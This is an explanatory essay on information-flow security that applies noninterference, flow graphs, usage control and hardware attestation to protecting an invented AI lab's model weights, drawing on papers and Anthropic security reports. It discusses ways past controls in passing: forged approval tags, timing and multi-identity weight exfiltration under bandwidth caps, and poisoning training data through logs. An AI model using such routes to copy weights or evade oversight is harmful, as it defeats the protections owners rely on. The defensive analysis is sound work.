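*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a property called noninterference, which concerns data's effects rather than permissions. The research institute SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes the original definition of noninterference. Deleting every command issued by users with high clearance from any run of the system should not change what users with low clearance see.

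This test is too strict for Trainer and Notebook. Deleting Trainer's commands would remove everything in scratch, so Trainer interferes with Notebook even if all it writes there is "step 4,000 finished". The owner cares only whether the contents of the weights bucket affect what Notebook sees. A narrower test compares two runs that differ only in those contents, and passes if Notebook sees the same thing in both.

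### Why one run is not enough

Suppose the weights bucket holds a single secret digit. A copying job reads the digit and writes it to scratch. A fixed job also reads the digit, but always writes 7.

| Secret digit | Notebook sees, with the copying job | Notebook sees, with the fixed job |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |

When the secret is 7, the two jobs produce identical runs. In both, Trainer reads a 7 and writes a 7, and Notebook reads a 7. The requests, the engine's decisions and the data are all the same, yet only the copying job leaks the secret. No test of that run alone can give the right answer for both jobs, because their runs differ only when the secret has another value.

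Clarkson and Schneider built a general theory around this difference. They call a run a trace and treat a system as the set of its possible traces. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces is acceptable. Access control is a trace property because it requires only that each request in a run be one the requester is allowed to make at that moment.

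A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, or in other words a set of sets of traces. It can therefore require a relationship between different runs. One example, which Clarkson and Schneider adapt from Zdancewic and Myers, is observational determinism:

```
for all runs t and t′:   t₀ ≈ t′₀   ⇒   t ≈ t′
```

Here t₀ is the first state of run t, and ≈ means "looks the same to Notebook". If two runs look the same to Notebook at the start, they must look the same at every later point. The fixed job satisfies this and the copying job doesn't. A known gap in the definition is that it ignores whether a run finishes. A job that hangs whenever the secret is 3 would pass, even though the lack of output could reveal something about the secret to Notebook.

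Tightening a system can also break a hyperproperty. If an access policy stays within the most access that the owner accepts, any stricter version does too, but Clarkson and Schneider show that a rule about information flow can fail when a system is tightened. In their example, a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the rule that its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. If a programmer then restricts the program to always output the secret bit, it does nothing that the original couldn't do, but it breaks the rule and reveals the secret every time.

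The rule about possible outputs misses a leak even in the original program. If that program picks each of its three options equally often, it outputs 1 two-thirds of the time when the secret is 1 and one-third of the time when the secret is 0, so anyone who sees several outputs can make a good guess at the secret. Observational determinism rejects both versions of the program.

A verifier can prove observational determinism by analysing two copies of a program side by side and showing that what Notebook can observe is always the same in both. But this requires the code of every job that reads the weights, and a new proof whenever someone edits that code. This is hardly practical for training code that researchers change daily. Usable checks therefore consider where a job can send data, without trying to determine what it sends.

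### Security labels

An older method attaches a label to each user and file. The Bell–LaPadula model, developed for military systems in the 1970s, uses levels such as "secret" and "public". Nobody may read data above their own level or write to a lower one. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, this model describes mechanisms that prevent illegal flow but does not define illegal flow. Noninterference provides a definition.

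Levels don't suit the invented company, because neither weights nor evals is simply more secret than the other. Trainer is allowed to have the weights but not the test questions. Each label can instead be the set of kinds of data that could have influenced an item, with W for weights, C for corpus and E for evals. Data may move from one place to another only if the destination's label includes everything in the source's label.

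The owner's original table gives Trainer the label {W, C} and Notebook the label {C}. Trainer can write to scratch only if the label on scratch includes W, and Notebook can read scratch only if that label omits W. No label can satisfy both conditions, so applying the rule reveals the fault before anyone runs a job.

The same rule also forbids a read that the owner wants to allow. Trainer computes the weights from the corpus, so the weights need the label {W, C}. EvalRunner reads the weights, but the table gives it no access to the corpus, so its label is {W, E}. To allow the read, the owner has to add C to EvalRunner's label and accept that a role with no permission to read the corpus will handle something made from it.

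A program could also enforce a simpler rule while jobs run, such as forbidding Trainer to write to scratch after it reads the weights. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, which forbids a system to write to the network after reading a file. The rule is a trace property, so a monitor can check it by watching one run. But it is stricter than noninterference, since it would also block the fixed job that always writes 7. An AWS policy can't express the rule either, because its conditions cover only the current request.

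### A graph of possible flows

The owner can check for indirect flows in advance by turning the permissions into a graph. Each read permission becomes an arrow from the bucket to the role, and each write permission an arrow from the role to the bucket. The company's 11 permitted requests give 11 arrows. Data in a bucket can reach a role if a path of arrows leads from the bucket to the role.

| Bucket | Roles that may read it | Other roles its data can reach |
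|---|---|---|
| weights | Trainer, EvalRunner | Notebook, Curator |
| corpus | Trainer, Notebook | EvalRunner, Curator |
| evals | EvalRunner | Trainer, Notebook, Curator |

The last column lists seven indirect flows. Before the company added the two buckets and Curator, there was only one, from corpus to EvalRunner through the weights.

Stopping Notebook from reading scratch would leave all seven indirect flows in place. The weights could still reach Notebook because EvalRunner can write them to logs, Curator can copy them from logs to corpus, and Notebook can read corpus. Stopping Curator from reading logs instead would leave only two indirect flows, from weights to Notebook through scratch and from corpus to EvalRunner. Making both changes would leave only the flow to EvalRunner, which the owner has accepted.

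Following the arrows backwards shows who can influence a bucket. EvalRunner may not write to corpus or change the weights, but someone who edits an evaluation job can plant text in logs, which Curator may then add to corpus. That person could poison the next model without write access to its training data.

### IoT:Poker

*Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) describes IoT:Poker, a tool that builds this kind of graph. It analyses AWS policies for connected devices such as locks and smoke sensors, which communicate through a central broker. Devices publish messages on named topics, such as floor1/room1/temp, and the broker forwards each message to the devices that subscribe to its topic. The policies determine which topics a device can publish on or receive.

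Topic names can have up to 256 bytes, so a graph with a point for every topic would be far too large. Instead, IoT:Poker uses an SMT solver to check each pair of certificates, the credentials that devices use to log in. For a sender c and a receiver c′, the question is:

```
is there a topic t such that
c may publish on t   ∧   c′ may subscribe to and receive t ?
```

If there is, the tool connects the two devices. It then searches the graph for longer paths. The user sorts devices into named groups, which Ceragioli and colleagues call security labels, and can make four kinds of query:

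| Query | What it checks |
|---|---|
| flow | data can get from one group to another |
| onlyKnows | only a chosen group can receive a device's data |
| onlyAffects | only a chosen group can influence a device |
| isolated | two groups can't influence each other |

Ceragioli and colleagues tested the tool on an invented smart building with 17 devices. They confirmed that only the fire alarm system could influence the elevator. They also found that data from a first-floor lock could reach a second-floor light bulb through a presence sensor.

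The cause was a wildcard in a device name. The policy let each bulb subscribe to a topic ending in the bulb's own name, and each device sets its own name when it connects. A bulb named "#" can therefore subscribe to a topic ending in "#", which the broker treats as "everything under this heading", and the bulb then receives messages meant for all the others. A reviewer could easily miss this, since the "#" doesn't appear in the policy.

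The speed test used 258 real policies from a public collection, assigned at random to devices. Building the graph took less than 64 seconds on a desktop computer, and 1,000 queries then took less than a tenth of a second. The 258 certificates form 66,564 ordered pairs, but on average only 65 pairs needed the tool's slowest method, which took about a quarter of a second per pair and almost nine seconds at worst.

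These results are good evidence that the method is fast enough for a network of this size, but weak evidence of how often real systems leak. The researchers designed the building themselves, and the larger networks combined policies from unrelated products. About 60% of the pairs in those larger networks could communicate directly.

### What storage buckets would require

Ceragioli and colleagues proved that their graph contains a path between two devices exactly when a series of messages could link them. The proof covers devices and a broker, so it would need several changes to apply to the invented company.

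IoT:Poker reads only the policies attached to a device's certificates. For buckets, each arrow would have to reflect the decision the engine reaches by combining policies, and the model by Barnett and colleagues could supply that decision. IoT:Poker's formal model also omits policy conditions and temporary credentials, which every AWS role uses. Ceragioli and colleagues describe how to add conditions.

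The question about topics carries over easily to file names:

```
is there a file name r such that
Trainer may write r   ∧   Notebook may read r ?
```

If Trainer could write only to scratch/checkpoints/* and Notebook could read only scratch/charts/*, no object name would match both patterns, so the tool would draw no connection through scratch, even though both roles use the bucket.

Policy changes over time are a harder problem, because a file can outlast the permission used to write it. Suppose that on Monday Trainer can write to scratch and Notebook can't read it. On Tuesday the owner removes Trainer's write access and gives Notebook read access. Neither day's policies contain a path from weights to Notebook, but on Tuesday Notebook can read a checkpoint that Trainer saved on Monday. To catch this, the tool would have to keep Trainer's old arrow to scratch for as long as any file Trainer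 wrote there exists.

The graph would also need arrows for every other channel that can carry data, including messages, databases, network connections and file names. A role that can list a bucket's files but not open them can still read their names, and a job could hide data in those names. If the tool leaves out a channel, it may miss a real flow.

### Why the graph overstates real flows

A path in the graph means only that data could move along it if every role on it passed on what it had read, which most roles don't do. EvalRunner could write the weights to logs, but a normal evaluation job doesn't need to, so the path from weights to Curator is probably harmless. The graph also doesn't record the order of events within a job. If a job writes a file to scratch before it opens the weights, that file can't contain anything from them.

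The graph also doesn't distinguish between small and large amounts of data, and uses the same arrow for a chart as for a complete copy of the weights. A chart made from 1,000 four-byte numbers holds at most four kilobytes of data, so it would take at least 250 million such charts to carry one terabyte of weights.

Even a test score counts as a flow of information from the evaluation data. If the company trains 32 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, that choice passes up to five bits about the test into the chosen weights. This breaks noninterference, but the company can't avoid that if it uses test scores to choose a model.

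How much the false alarms matter depends on whether the owner is worried about accidents or attackers. Many of the paths are unrealistic as accidents, but they are much more realistic if an attacker controls a job's code and can make it copy anything it reads. Ceragioli and colleagues treat each device as a black box because they assume that an attacker can take full control of it. This also saves work, because the owner has to repeat the analysis only when someone changes a policy, not when someone changes a job's code.

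The owner can remove a false alarm by putting a small, fixed program between Trainer and scratch. Only this program would have permission to write to scratch, and it would accept only a short list of numbers. The path would still be in the graph, so someone would have to review the program and record why the flow is acceptable.

For the test questions, the company could put a unique string of characters in every evaluation file and have Curator reject any log that contains it. This takes little work and catches files that were copied whole. It won't catch a question that EvalRunner copied without the string, or one that a model has paraphrased.

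### Models that contain restricted data

Training changes the form of data, so a search for copies won't reveal where it has gone. Suppose a corpus has a legal folder and a medical folder, each open to different staff, and the company trains an internal assistant on both. A lawyer with no access to the medical folder may be able to get its contents by asking the assistant. The storage engine receives no request for the medical files when the lawyer asks, because the assistant answers from what it learned in training.

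Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that training an existing model further on a company's own data (fine-tuning) can leak confidential material to unauthorised users. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici describe the same risk in *DOMBA* for any language model trained on documents with access restrictions.

The strict label rule would give the assistant the labels of both folders, so only people with access to both could use it. If 200 employees may read the legal folder and 100 may read the medical folder, but only five may read both, only those five could use the assistant.

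*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping what a model learns from each security domain separate. A security domain is a set of records that require the same credentials. The method leaves a general model's weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each domain. When somebody asks a question, the surrounding system looks up that person's access rights and uses only the matching adapters.

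Under this design, the system never uses the medical adapter for the lawyer, so two runs that differ only in the medical records give the lawyer the same answers, as noninterference requires. The argument holds only if the general model contains no restricted data, the login system identifies users correctly, and the software selects the right adapters.

People with access to several domains are harder to serve. *Permissioned LLMs* compares three methods: using several adapters at once and averaging their effects (Activate), merging the adapters into one (Merge), and training a new adapter on each combination of domains (Union). One measure of success is how much the accuracy on a domain's questions changes when the system uses adapters for other domains. For a user with two domains, the differences with the Llama-3.1-8B model were:

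| Test set | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

Union worked best on all three, but the number of combinations can double with each new domain. Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, although a company would need adapters only for those its staff have. Jayaraman and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach doesn't support deep hierarchies of overlapping domains, which many companies have.

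### How to test the separation

Jayaraman and colleagues also measured separation with membership inference, a technique for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data, often from how confidently the model predicts it. An auditor turns on the legal adapter, for example, and tries to tell legal training texts from medical ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With one domain per user, most scores were above 0.9. The lowest, 0.77, came from a set of medical questions that the researchers split into artificial domains with similar content.

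They interpret a high score as strong access control. The score is useful for detecting a system that loads the wrong adapter, but a legal adapter that had memorised a few medical texts could still score well, as long as it recognised the legal texts better. A more direct test for leaks would compare the legal adapter with one that was definitely never trained on the medical folder. The argument about which adapters the system uses is therefore stronger evidence of separation than the score.

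Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, use the same measure but interpret it in the opposite way. Their merged adapters scored about 0.61 on SimpleQA, and they consider a score above 0.5 a sign that the method doesn't provide strong privacy guarantees. By Jayaraman and colleagues' standard, 0.61 is also poor, but because it is too low; Jayaraman and colleagues' merged adapters scored 0.92 with the same base model, test set and type of attack.

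The difference may come from how much the adapters learned. In *PermDoRA*, the merged Llama adapters answered about 0.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so they had little knowledge to keep separate or to leak. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that their system is a way to combine adapters, not a mechanism for strict isolation.

### One model for everyone

Other researchers keep all the restricted knowledge in one model and try to control what it reveals. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle signal to each question based on the user's rights, and train the model to give sensitive answers only when the signal permits it. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead changes the model's internal activations while it answers. This avoids extra training, which the paper describes as too resource-intensive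 with many adapters.

These methods could be cheaper and easier to use than separate adapters, but they offer weaker assurance. The medical records still influence the weights that produce the lawyer's answers, so the owner relies on the model's behaviour in every conversation. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cautions that models can appear to respect access limits and then fail on real data or detailed conditions. Separate adapters are better for records that must not leak, and leaving those records out of training is safer still.

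Separate adapters don't solve the problem for the company's frontier model, because Trainer uses the whole corpus to produce one set of weights. The owner would have to remove restricted documents before training or limit the model's users to people who may see all of them.

The model's answers also reveal something about the weights. Someone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate the original without access to any bucket. The owner can limit how much each user learns, for instance by capping the number of questions, but can't require noninterference, because a model whose answers didn't depend on its weights would be useless.

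## Rules about approvals, quantities and purposes

A cap on how many questions each user may ask a model depends on the past. The next question doesn't contain the number of earlier ones, so the authorization engine can't apply the cap by looking at that question alone. The owner of the invented company's weights wants five other rules that depend on more than the current request:

- Two people must approve each evaluation run that reads the weights.
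- Nobody may both change a training file and approve the change.
- No more than a set volume of data may leave the secure network each day.
- EvalRunner may use the weights only for inference, which means running the model to get answers from it.
- Anyone who makes a temporary copy of the weights must delete it after use.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce. A monitor here is a mechanism, such as a firewall or an authorization engine, that watches a system run one step at a time and halts it if the next step would break a rule. It has information only about the current run so far, so it can't predict later steps or compare the run with others that might have happened.

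Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- The rule is a trace property, so each run obeys or breaks it by itself.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put that right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that some bad thing never happens. The question of who can gain a right is also called "safety", but that is a different use of the word. Noninterference fails the first condition because checking it requires comparing runs.

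A rule that a job must eventually delete its copy fails the third condition. However long the job has kept the copy, it could still delete it later, so there is no point at which it has broken the rule.

The duty to delete a copy becomes a safety property if it has a 24-hour deadline, but a monitor still can't enforce it. Schneider explains this with a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after a program halts, so if the monitor halts the job after 23 hours, the copy will still be on the disk at the deadline. A limit on the program's own steps would be enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps.

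| Rule | Can a monitor that only halts programs enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Two approvals before a read | yes, if it remembers who approved |
| Different people change and approve a file | yes, if it remembers who changed the file |
| Daily volume limit | yes, if it keeps a running total |
| Inference only | no, because it sees the read but not the purpose |
| Deletion after use | no, because it can't make a job delete anything |

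Basin (2012) confirms that Schneider's monitors can enforce access rules based on past events. To do this, a monitor must store information about those events, but AWS's authorization engine keeps no history of requests that a policy could refer to. Another program has to keep the history and pass a summary of it to the engine as an attribute.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a rule that privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour. A policy can express this rule if each request carries the time since the last login. A solver can then prove that the policy denies every request with a reported time over an hour, but the owner has to trust the login system to report the time correctly.

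### Two-person approval

Suppose Dana, a researcher, wants to start an evaluation run as EvalRunner. When somebody starts a session as an AWS role, they can attach tags to it, and policies can test those tags. The owner adds this statement to the weights bucket's policy:

```
deny EvalRunner reading weights/*  unless  approved = "yes"
```

As with the nationality rule, the owner has to check that requests without the attribute also fail. The solver searches for a request that satisfies

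```
allowed  ∧  role = EvalRunner  ∧  a = read
∧  r begins with "weights/"
∧  ¬(approvedExists  ∧  approved = "yes")
```

The formula is unsatisfiable, so EvalRunner can't read any file in the bucket without the tag. A careless grant in another policy can't undo this deny. But the proof doesn't establish how the tag got its value:

| Who approved the run | Engine's decision |
|---|---|
| Dana's colleagues Lee and Omar | allowed |
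| Lee, twice | allowed |
| nobody, because Dana set the tag herself | allowed |

The engine receives the same request in all three cases, so no condition on this tag can separate them.

The owner can replace the "approved" tag with three tags, requester, approver1 and approver2, and deny the read unless all three are present and different. AWS policies can compare one tag with another, so the solver can prove that no read succeeds with the same name in both approver tags. However, a case-sensitive comparison would count "Lee" and "lee" as two approvers. A case-insensitive comparison fixes that, but if Lee has a second login called lee-admin, it will still count as a different person.

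Dana could also fill in the tags with her colleagues' names. To prevent this, the owner sets up an approval service and allows only that service to start sessions as EvalRunner. A solver can check this too, by searching for any other principal with the permission:

```
p may start a session as EvalRunner  ∧  p ≠ ApprovalService
```

If this formula is unsatisfiable, only the service can supply the tags. The owner also has to search for multi-step routes, because anyone who can edit EvalRunner's trust policy or the service's code could approve their own runs.

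The approval service is now the monitor with a memory. For each run, it keeps a set of approvers:

| Event | Approvers on record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dana requests a run | none | the run waits |
| Lee approves | Lee | the run waits |
| Lee approves again | Lee | the run waits |
| Dana approves | Lee | the service ignores her, as she is the requester |
| Omar approves | Lee, Omar | the session starts and the service clears the record |
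| Dana requests another run | none | the run waits |

A programmer can write these rules as states and transitions, and a solver can prove that no session starts with fewer than two names on record. Schneider adds that a monitor enforcing such rules must see every relevant event, and that the program it watches must not be able to change the monitor's record. If EvalRunner could write to the list of approvers, it could add names itself, and the proof would not show that two people had approved the session.

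One approval still covers every read until the session expires, so Dana could get approval to test a small model and then read frontier-7. To prevent this, the service can tag the session with the approved model's name, and the policy can limit reads to files under that name. But the owner still has to trust the login system to ensure that Lee and Omar are different people, and trust both of them to look at a request before approving it.

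### Two-party approval at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Frontier model security* (2023) recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Staff would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. According to Anthropic, major technology companies already used this arrangement widely.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system for model weights. It is part of ASL-3, the stronger set of protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This rule involves two people in total, whereas the invented company's rule involves three, Dana and two approvers.

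Anthropic says the approval system makes it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account can get the weights, but it doesn't claim to be secure against all its own staff. ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines to include anyone who can request temporary access to the systems that process the weights. Attacks by the staff who use the approval system are therefore out of scope.

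In 2025 Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. A solver can find such exceptions if they are in the policies. In the invented company, the owner could remove the condition role = EvalRunner from the formula above and check which principals can read the weights without approval. The solver would return Trainer, because the new rule doesn't cover it.

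Anthropic's February 2026 report still lists approval by a second employee, but omits some details for public safety reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's next report on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists two-party approval among ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the approval system has a known weakness.

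### Changing and approving training data

Anyone who can both add a file to the training corpus and approve it can poison the next model without help. Separation of duty, a principle long used in accounting, prevents this by giving the steps of a sensitive task to different people.

The simplest version of an approval rule forbids anyone to hold both the permission to change files and the permission to approve those changes. A solver can check this rule against the current policies if the owner supplies a record of which people can use which roles. Without that record, the check could pass even though one person can use one role to change files and another to approve the changes.

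This version has a gap because permissions change. Dana could edit a file on Monday, move to the review team on Tuesday and approve her own edit. She never holds both permissions at once, so a check on either day will pass. The rule is also stricter than the owner needs, because people in a small team may have to edit some files and review others.

A more flexible version applies the rule to each file. Suppose an internal service uses Cedar policies to decide which training files Trainer may read. Each file has a record of who last changed it and who approved it, and the policy permits the read only if

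```
resource.changedBy != resource.approvedBy
```

If either attribute is missing, the condition causes an error and the permit doesn't apply, so the file stays blocked. A solver can prove that this permit never lets Trainer read a file with the same name in both attributes. But the rule can still fail if the record is out of date or incomplete:

- Omar approves a file, and Dana then edits it again. The two names still differ, although nobody has approved the new version. The service can prevent this by recording a hash of the approved file, a short value computed from its contents, and comparing it with the current file's hash.
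- Lee plants text in an evaluation log, and Curator copies it into the corpus. The record names Curator as the one who changed the file, so Lee can approve it. Preventing this requires a record of where the text came from.

Anthropic applies similar rules to code. Its 2025 report describes extra reviews for some changes to repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Authors must also sign their changes cryptographically, which connects each version to the holder of a particular key.

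The company also uses its Claude models to help review routine changes, including small updates to already approved changes. An owner who did this would have to decide whether an AI agent counts as a second reviewer. If Dana can write the agent's instructions, its approval may not be independent of hers.

### Limits on volume

Suppose frontier-7 takes up two terabytes, stored as 2,000 files of one gigabyte each. To help researchers investigate faults, the owner lets EvalRunner copy one file at a time to a debugging server outside the secure network. Each copy moves only 0.05% of the model, but 2,000 permitted copies, one of each file, would put the complete model on the debugging server.

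A solver can prove that no request transfers more than one gigabyte, and this remains true throughout the theft. To limit the total, the owner needs a counter, here called "total", which holds the number of gigabytes that have left the network today. With a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, the counter's rules are:

```
at midnight:        total = 0
allow a transfer:   only if  total + size ≤ 50
after a transfer:   total′ = total + size
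```

A solver can prove that these rules work for any number of transfers. It searches for a permitted transfer that takes the total from an acceptable value to an unacceptable one:

```
total ≤ 50  ∧  total + size ≤ 50
∧  total′ = total + size  ∧  total′ > 50
```

This is unsatisfiable, so no permitted transfer can take the total above 50 gigabytes. Since the total starts at zero, it never exceeds 50. AWS policies can't add two attributes, but they can compare a number with a fixed limit. If each transfer is at most one gigabyte, a policy could instead require the total so far to be at most 49.

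The proof assumes that the counter changes before the next decision. Suppose 100 requests for one gigabyte each arrive at once when the total is 49 gigabytes. If the engine evaluates them all before the counter changes, it will allow them all, and the day's total will reach 149 gigabytes. The counter therefore has to reserve each transfer's share of the limit before the transfer begins.

The protection also depends on how the owner defines the limit. At 50 gigabytes a day, copying the model takes 40 days. If the limit applies to each identity separately, a thief with five stolen identities can copy it in eight days. If the limit resets at midnight, a thief can send 50 gigabytes just before and another 50 just after, which a limit on any 24-hour period would prevent. A thief who accepts a less precise copy, with each weight stored in four bits instead of 16, needs to send only 500 gigabytes,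 which takes ten days.

The limit has to apply where data leaves the secure network, not to reads from the weights bucket, because every evaluation run has to load all two terabytes into a server's memory. A bucket policy doesn't control what leaves the network. Schneider points out that a rule about sending data works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of doing so, and that some of these may be hard to find. For example, a counter on the main internet connection would miss data that leaves through a backup service or on a disk.

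RAND noted in 2024 that frontier models already took up terabytes and would probably keep growing, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent. Anthropic takes advantage of this size by limiting outbound bandwidth. In 2025 it called the limits preliminary and considered them more unusual and experimental than its other controls. It expects to lower them until even an attacker with broad access to its systems would have great difficulty copying the weights before anyone noticed. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its network, which also improved its ability to detect attacks.

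The February 2026 report claims only that the limits make copying terabytes of weights slower and easier to detect. It gives no transfer rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. A limit also protects the weights only if somebody responds in time. If staff take three days to notice a theft, the thief could already have copied up to 150 gigabytes under the invented company's limit.

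Isolating the weights from outside networks would protect them further. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had not focused on physical security to match. It plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

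### Usage control

In 2004 Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published a model called usage control, which treats counters and approvals as part of the access decision. It combines authorizations based on attributes of the principal and the resource, obligations the principal must fulfill, and conditions in the surroundings, such as the time.

Under usage control, the engine keeps checking a request during access and can end the access partway through. Using a resource can also change the attributes that later decisions depend on. If EvalRunner starts a long transfer and the day's total reaches the 50-gigabyte limit halfway through, the engine cuts the transfer off, whereas an engine that decides only at the start would let it finish.

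Attributes that change with use make the rules easier to state but harder to verify. They turn the policy into a system with many states, so checking one request at a time is no longer enough. The rules resemble the commands that Harrison and colleagues studied, which test rights and then change them. The invented company can keep the analysis manageable with a counter that stops at 50 and a fixed list of approvers.

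Obligations in Park and Sandhu's basic model apply before or during use. A duty to delete a copy afterwards is harder to include, because the engine has already granted the access and can no longer deny it.

### Deleting copies

Schneider discusses a similar problem, in which a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the goods, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Likewise, the owner can deny a job further reads until it deletes its last copy. The owner needs a record of outstanding copies, and the solver can prove that no read succeeds while the record lists one. The rule gives a job that needs more data a reason to delete its copy, but it has no effect on a thief who already has the whole model.

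The owner could have the storage service delete the copies instead. A rule on the bucket can remove each file after a day, so the deletion doesn't depend on the job. But the rule affects only files in that bucket, and a record that one file is gone doesn't prove that nobody made another copy.

Encryption can turn the duty into a rule about access. The owner encrypts each temporary copy with its own key and denies all use of that key after the deadline. A solver can then check this formula:

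```
decryption allowed  ∧  time > deadline
```

If the formula describing an allowed use of the key after the deadline is unsatisfiable, nobody can use the key after that date, as long as the check includes every permission to use it. The encrypted copy of the weights becomes useless, even if it stays on a disk for years. However, a job that decrypted the weights before the deadline may have saved them in readable form.

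### Limiting the weights to inference

EvalRunner has to read the same files to test the model, train it further or copy it. The owner could require a purpose attribute with the value "inference", and a solver could prove that no read succeeds without it. But the job that requests the weights may also supply the attribute, in which case it can give a false purpose.

Restricting what a program can do with the weights is safer. RAND observed that most uses of weights don't require full read access. Researchers who can only send questions to a service and receive answers can't use it to train the model further. In February 2026 Anthropic considered testing a system in which all work with its models, including internal research and training, would use restricted interfaces. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists this as a candidate project, but it wasn't one of the two the company had begun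 by April.

The service itself still has to read the weights, so the owner needs to know which program is running. Hardware attestation can establish this:

1. When the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip.
3. The service that holds the decryption key for the weights checks the signature and compares the measurement with an approved value.
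4. If they match, it releases the decryption key to that software only.

The measurement is an attribute that a policy can test, and AWS's key service supports such conditions for its isolated virtual machines, called Nitro Enclaves. If H is the measurement of the approved inference program, the solver searches for

```
decryption allowed  ∧  role = EvalRunner
∧  ¬(measurementExists  ∧  measurement = H)
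```

If this formula is unsatisfiable, EvalRunner can't decrypt the weights with any other program. This guarantee is much stronger than a declared purpose, because a job can't change its measurement by changing a tag.

Attestation identifies the program without showing that it behaves well. If the approved program has a debugging option that writes its memory to a disk, it can leak the weights and still have the right measurement. Schneider notes that a system needs no monitor if somebody can prove in advance that the program never breaks the rule. Attestation would then confirm that the server is running the program covered by the proof. Proving this for inference software as complex as vLLM would be a large undertaking.

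A server also has to decrypt the weights before using them, and an administrator of the server might then read them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside protected hardware. Computing on data without decrypting it is also possible, but it is far too slow for frontier models.

With attestation and confidential computing, the owner must trust fewer administrators but more hardware. The chip must measure software correctly and protect its secret key, since anyone who obtained that key could sign a false measurement. Each software update changes the measurement, so someone also has to update the approved value. A person who can do this alone can admit any program, so this change should require two approvals as well.

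In February 2026 Anthropic also considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research and development. It chose instead the isolated environment and a project to check whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. By October the company had a prototype of that check running on its production systems. The check could reveal that someone had altered or replaced the weights, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from copying them or using them for another purpose.

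A developer must also trust the companies that host its models. A critical post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the weights can be no more secure than those providers' systems. It concludes that Anthropic probably lacks the protection its safety policy requires against corporate espionage teams at the providers. This is an outsider's inference, not evidence of a breach, and Anthropic's deputy security chief has responded to it. But the basic point is sound for ordinary cloud storage, because the provider controls both the authorization engine and the hardware.

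Confidential computing could reduce that dependence, though the provider would still have physical access to the machines. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report says the company expects the weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access and protection against insiders, but a solver that analyses only Anthropic's policies can't check whether the partners have them.
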